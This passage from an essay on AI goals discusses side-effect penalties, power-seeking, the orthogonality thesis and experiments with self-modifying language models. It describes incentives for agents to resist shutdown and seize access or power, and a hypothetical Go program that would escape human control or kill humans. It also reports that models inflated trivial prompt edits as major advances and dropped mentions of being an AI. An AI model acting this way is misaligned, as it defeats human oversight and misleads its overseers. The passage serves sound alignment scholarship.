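If the food disappears by default, this value is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the food. The researchers prove that no course of action in such an environment earns more extra reward than the default.

The experiments tested the method in small grid worlds. In Sushi, interference means taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a person can eat it. In the others, side effects mean breaking a vase or pushing a box where it cannot be recovered. The table gives the average number of such events per episode.

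| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with a default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with a default, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

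The exact version with a default worked perfectly wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximate version, which estimates the values with a small neural network, still caused about one side effect per episode with three boxes. That is a large improvement on three side effects per episode, but a grid with three boxes is much simpler than a laboratory.

The starting point of the comparison matters too. In another example, an agent opens a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. At each step, some earlier methods compare the effects of the agent's action with what would happen if it did nothing from then on. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave the vase to break, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the effects with what would have happened if the agent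 had done nothing from the beginning. The door would then have stayed shut and the vase intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Giving every state equal weight makes the results depend on the agent's ontology. Suppose the robot's model has only two states, "flask intact" and "flask broken". Breaking the flask rules out one of two possible future tasks. If the robot learns to distinguish ten levels of liquid in an intact flask, breaking it rules out ten of eleven. The robot would protect the flask more strongly, although nobody's interest in flasks has changed. Anything missing from its model gets no protection, so a robot whose states do not include the ventilation could still switch off the fans. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities of future tasks from people, which would help with the weights but would not add the missing states.

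### When keeping options open means gaining power

The more serious objection is that an agent that values its options has a reason to acquire more of them. Suppose getting the keys to the storeroom would raise the robot's chance of success at each of its three possible tasks from 0.6 to 0.8, a gain of 0.2 whichever task the chemists choose. A tool that raised its chance of success at only one task from 0.6 to 0.9 would add 0.1 on average across the three. Uncertainty about its goals therefore makes the robot favour things that help with almost any task, such as access, money and influence over people.

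Krakovna and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can bring about many different states. An agent that maximised its empowerment would avoid some irreversible damage, but it would also have a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues remove much of this incentive from their extra reward by using an idle robot as the default. The formula does not reward the agent for completing a future task faster than the idle robot could, and the idle robot would not have got the keys.

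The robot may still want the keys for its present task, because the default limits only the extra reward. It may also have a reason to resist being switched off if the chemists decide to do so because of something it did. An idle robot would still be running and able to complete future tasks, so the formula counts the shutdown as a loss. If the chemists would have switched off an idle robot anyway, resisting brings no extra reward.

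The default also has a drawback, because it gives the robot no reason to practise skills that the chemists might need later. An idle robot would not have learned to use a pipette, so the extra reward gives no credit for learning to use one, just as it gives none for collecting keys. Designers who want the robot to prepare for future goals have to reward some increases in ability and not others.

One way to distinguish between them is to consider whose options an action affects. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that Krakovna and colleagues' extra reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. If the robot put all the flasks on a shelf that only it could reach, it could still complete every task, but the chemists could not. *Be Considerate* instead rewards an agent for what others in the environment can expect to achieve after it acts. A robot with this reward would leave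 the flasks within the chemists' reach, and might learn to pipette if that helped them. However, it would need to predict what the chemists will want to do, and they may not have thought of it yet.

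## Whether a wider view leads an agent to revise its final goals

A robot that learns more chemistry may have to work out what the word "pure" in its goal now means. It might also understand the goal and question whether it is worth having. People sometimes do this, and give up a career or cause after many years. If greater understanding had the same effect on machines, designers would have less reason to fear that a very capable agent would pursue a pointless goal, but also less reason to trust it to keep a good one.

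The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, implies that intelligence alone need not lead an agent to revise its final goals, since an agent could be clever or stupid to almost any degree and still have almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent could excel at all of these while wanting only to count grains of sand. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which goals people will actually build into machines or how easy it would be to build in a particular goal.

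### Stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, connect this thesis with the frame problem. They use Omohundro's example of a computer whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. Existing chess programs beat every human player but threaten nobody, because they represent nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's computer becomes dangerous only when it considers that it would play better with more processors, that it needs electricity, and that it cannot play if it is switched off. These considerations lie outside the frame of chess, where a frame is whatever a reasoner treats as relevant.

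People step outside the same frame for other reasons. An adult playing a small child may lose on purpose so that both enjoy the game, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for a good way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

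They then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Those who worry about such a program suppose that some thoughts would occur to it and others would not. Müller and Cannon list four of the first kind and ten of the second, including these:

| Thoughts the program is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| It can win by bribing its opponent, so it should rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
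| It cannot win if somebody turns it off | Some things are more important than winning at Go |
| Dominating the world would improve its chances | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon think the line between the columns is arbitrary, because a program that can work out how banks and power stations bear on a game of Go should also be able to recognize that it is relevant to ask whether winning matters. They do not share Jaeger's view that algorithms can never switch frames. They argue that an agent able to leave the frame of Go has no obvious reason not to question its own goal too.

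They conclude that a standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to move between frames. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. They could not find one kind of intelligence that would both let a machine escape human control and keep the orthogonality thesis plausible, though they accept that they may have missed one.

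### What makes a thought relevant

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by taking four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise and considering each in turn:

- **The agent cannot reflect on its final goals.** Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligent agent can by definition do whatever people can.
- **It can reflect but does not.** He leaves this open and suggests that it may depend on the design.
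- **It reflects but does not revise its goals.** He thinks this is what would usually happen.
- **It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because in AI an agent's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

He argues for the third possibility by applying the argument for goal preservation to an agent that is questioning its goal instead of considering an update. In his example, a machine that makes paperclips wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips, and by that criterion its current goal is usually better.

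Häggström can also use the argument to answer the two lists. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also come to accept it. Every thought in the table is weakly accessible to a superintelligent program. But greater intelligence can make a proposition harder to accept, as it does with "the moon is made of green cheese". If the program takes "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins at Go", it will judge false the claim that, other things being equal, killing all humans is bad, because the number of wins is one of the things that stay equal.

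On this account, the line between the columns is not arbitrary. Electricity is relevant because the program loses without it, and honour is not relevant in that way. The program considers things beyond the board because it aims to win, so it can consider many such things without giving up that goal. The general is not a counterexample, because she gives up a battle to win the war, which means dropping an instrumental goal for a higher one. To do what Müller and Cannon have in mind, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and she would need some other aim by which to judge it.

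Müller and Cannon have therefore shown that a capable agent could consider revising its final goal, which Häggström grants, but not that it would revise it. They do point out that people reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so anyone who expects machines to be different needs to explain why.

Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise either. Alternatively, Dung suggests, people and machines may differ because developers can choose what a machine learns to maximise independently of how capable it becomes. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims in life because they do not clearly know what they want.

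The first explanation risks making the claim impossible to refute, since one can always say that any goal a person gave up was never final. Häggström ran into this problem when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maker could not see that ecosystems matter more. He answered that if the machine switched, its goal was never simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. Häggström later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what he is defending.

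### If there are moral facts

Häggström thinks his reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- **Realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
- **Cognitivism,** in the sense he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- **Internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

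The robot might learn that its measurements were helping somebody to make a poison. If only the first two claims were true, it could know that this was wrong and carry on measuring. If all three were true, it would stop, and it would no longer judge goals by its present goal. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. He adds that their truth might not be good for people, because the true morality could favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure.

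Müller and Cannon suspect that their opponents rely on relativism, the view that no goal is really better than any other, without saying so. Häggström answers that he is sceptical about objective moral truth and still argues about ethics almost every day. His reply requires only that the agent not care which goals are better by some standard other than its own, which can be true even if relativism is false.

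Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% towards internalism. But Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligent agent moral. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to act on them. Internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor is not sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because he is using words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Similarly, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill. Internalism would imply only that the machine had not made a real moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

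This reply moves the difficulty to Häggström's second claim. If intelligence guaranteed sincere moral judgement, then under strong internalism an intelligent agent would be motivated to act on its moral judgements, so Dung has to hold that intelligence guarantees at most the ability to give correct answers. Bostrom had allowed for the same position by suggesting that an agent might plan superbly yet lack a faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that, if realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. That argument depends mostly on the AI being a genuine moral agent, and high intelligence may not be enough to make it one.

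### When the present goal is unclear

Häggström's argument assumes that the agent has a goal definite enough to judge other goals by. The laboratory robot may not have one, if nothing in its program determines how to weigh accuracy against finishing by five or satisfying the chemists. The question of which set of goals is best by its present goals may then have no single answer. Accuracy and the chemists' satisfaction might both count against the five o'clock deadline, so the robot could, on reflection, drop the deadline for reasons it already had. Another robot with the same three aims might consider them in a different order and keep the deadline.

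People seem to be more like this robot than like the paperclip maker. Bostrom observes that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are, and may change some of them to remove inconsistencies. They also make choices that they expect will change their goals, as when someone who does not much like children decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. Häggström regards it as an open question whether people have final goals at all.

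So the two sides may be describing different agents. Häggström's argument works well for an agent with one clear aim and no other source of judgement, while Müller and Cannon's expectation is more reasonable for an agent with several aims that it can use to criticise one another. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) seems to concern the second kind. It suggests that an AI able to reflect on how it acquired its goals might not endorse them, particularly if people had controlled it by coercion. An agent that wanted only paperclips would not object to how it acquired that goal.

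Which kind developers will build depends partly on how goals arise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects a strict separation of intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Dung cites reinforcement learning as evidence for such a separation. Developers can train much the same system to maximise almost any reward, including a pointless one, and programs have learned to go round in circles in a video game because this earned points. However, a system trained on a reward may not end up aiming at that reward, just as people use birth control even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn a very wide range of abilities from just any reward.

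### Changing a goal to deal with others

Even an agent with one clear goal may have reason to give it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful agent captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and issues an ultimatum. If the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger agent will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips; otherwise it will destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across. Switching leads to more paperclips, so it serves the old goal. Häggström notes that this reasoning holds under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under functional decision theory. Some supporters of functional decision theory favour it partly because it would make an agent immune to such blackmail.

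Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, work through many cases of this kind. They expect an agent to change its utility function mainly when three conditions hold:

- It expects the change to bring better results by its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

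Promises are the simplest case. Suppose a second robot could lend the laboratory robot a better balance today, which would yield 10 extra measurements. In return, the laboratory robot promises to clean the second robot's sensors tomorrow, which would mean taking 3 fewer measurements. Once it has used the balance, the laboratory robot would do better to break the promise. The second robot can predict this, so it refuses to lend the balance. But if the laboratory robot visibly changes its utility function so that it also cares about keeping promises, it gets the balance and ends up 7 measurements ahead.

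But becoming incapable of lying can be a mistake. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if it cannot tell which it faces. An agent known to be honest would always announce a strong castle, so the attacker could infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the agent that everybody knows might lie loses 2.

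A series of sensible changes can also ruin the original goal. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With invented numbers, the paperclip maker's choices might look like this:

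| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by its function at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Join the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Later, fight the stronger agent | 40 | 40 | ½ × 40 + ½ × 40 = 40 |
| Later, adopt its goal | 0 | 400 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 400 = 200 |

The agent makes the better choice each time according to its current utility function, but ends up with no paperclips and a dislike of them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could protect itself by accepting only changes that are improvements according to every utility function it has ever had. The thumbtack maker would then have less reason to trust the agent, because it would still reject any change that was not an improvement according to its original function, which valued paperclips.

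These cases count against only the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Miller and colleagues distinguish this from a weak version, on which each such pair is possible in some environment. Their examples do not refute the weak version, because an agent far more powerful than everything around it has no need to please anyone. The examples also do not support Müller and Cannon's expectation, since the agents change their goals without asking whether those goals are worthwhile.

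### Where revised goals might settle

If an agent keeps revising its goals, the changes form a path through the goal space. Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, asks where such a path could stop. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could stop at almost any point. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, there is probably only one stopping point. There could also be a moderate number of them, or none, in which case the goals would keep changing forever.

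Suppose a robot divides its concern between accuracy and the chemists' approval, and *x* is the share it gives to accuracy. Suppose also that each round of reflection strengthens whichever aim is already ahead, according to this rule:

*x_new = 3x² − 2x³*

A robot that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, then 0.72, and ends up caring only about accuracy. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, then 0.28, and ends up caring only about approval. The starting points that lead to a resting point are its basin of attraction, and here the two basins meet at 0.5. Häggström suggests that designers in such a world would have to find out which resting points were acceptable and start the agent in the right basin. They would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but more than if every starting point led to the same resting point.

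Critics of orthogonality therefore need to show only that some goals do not last, not that all advanced agents end up alike. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes Armstrong for defending the thesis by attacking the stronger claim that all superintelligences of human design would have one of a small set of goals.

Competition could make goals converge. Miller and colleagues imagine many agents that have the same technology, compete for scarce resources, and can't agree on limits. Each can gain a small advantage by giving more weight to winning over other agents and less to its original goal. Any agent that holds back dies, so the survivors end up giving almost all their weight to influence.

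The online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) expects a different outcome. It grants that a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its final goal, but doubts that such a machine would last. The machine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of the world, as de Blanc's agent does with its goal, while its rivals would avoid that work by pursuing intelligence for its own sake. The essay predicts that the eventual winners among these agents will value intelligence above all, which may not be good for people.

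An agent can also pursue intelligence as a means to paperclips, and the essay does not establish that the translation would be enough of a disadvantage to matter. It concedes that a machine with a foolish goal might win once and then have no rivals, though it argues that holding on to power would still take a great deal of thought. More importantly, selection differs from revision because if agents with narrow goals die out, the typical goal changes even though no agent has revised its own. Knowing which robots would survive a war is therefore little help to a designer who wants to predict what a particular robot will do after reflecting.

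### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Researchers have begun to observe what language models do when they can revise their own values, at least as written in their instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Runs normally ended after 20 versions at most. In some runs Stroganov gave the model no goal, in others he told it to make itself happier, and in the rest he told it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. The table shows how many of the three runs in each condition ended with the model declaring itself finished.

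| Model | No goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue, and it reached version 101. Many of its changes swapped one adjective for another, though the model described them as major advances. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through repeated revision. But when told to become happier, GPT-4o had removed every mention of being an AI by version 10, and in one run Grok-4 renamed itself Lumen.

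This looks a little like Häggström's picture, in which some paths of revision settle and others keep changing. But the shared values are poor evidence that reflection leads to moral truth, because developers had trained all six models to be helpful assistants. Stroganov also measured only what the prompts said, not how the models then behaved. Although the prompts changed, the models judged each new version with the same trained parameters, so they never revised their most basic criterion.

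Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied agents that did have a clear criterion, a score on a programming task. Each agent improved its program over many sessions and began every session by reading a short statement of values. One statement favoured bold changes and another favoured caution. When the statements stayed fixed, bold agents scored best and cautious ones worst on a programming contest problem. When the researchers let agents rewrite their statements, the score differences between groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size. Most of the rewritten statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

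Based on Häggström's argument, we would expect agents to reshape their values to suit the task, since they could judge everything else by their score. The argument does not explain why the bold agents scored significantly lower when they could revise their values.
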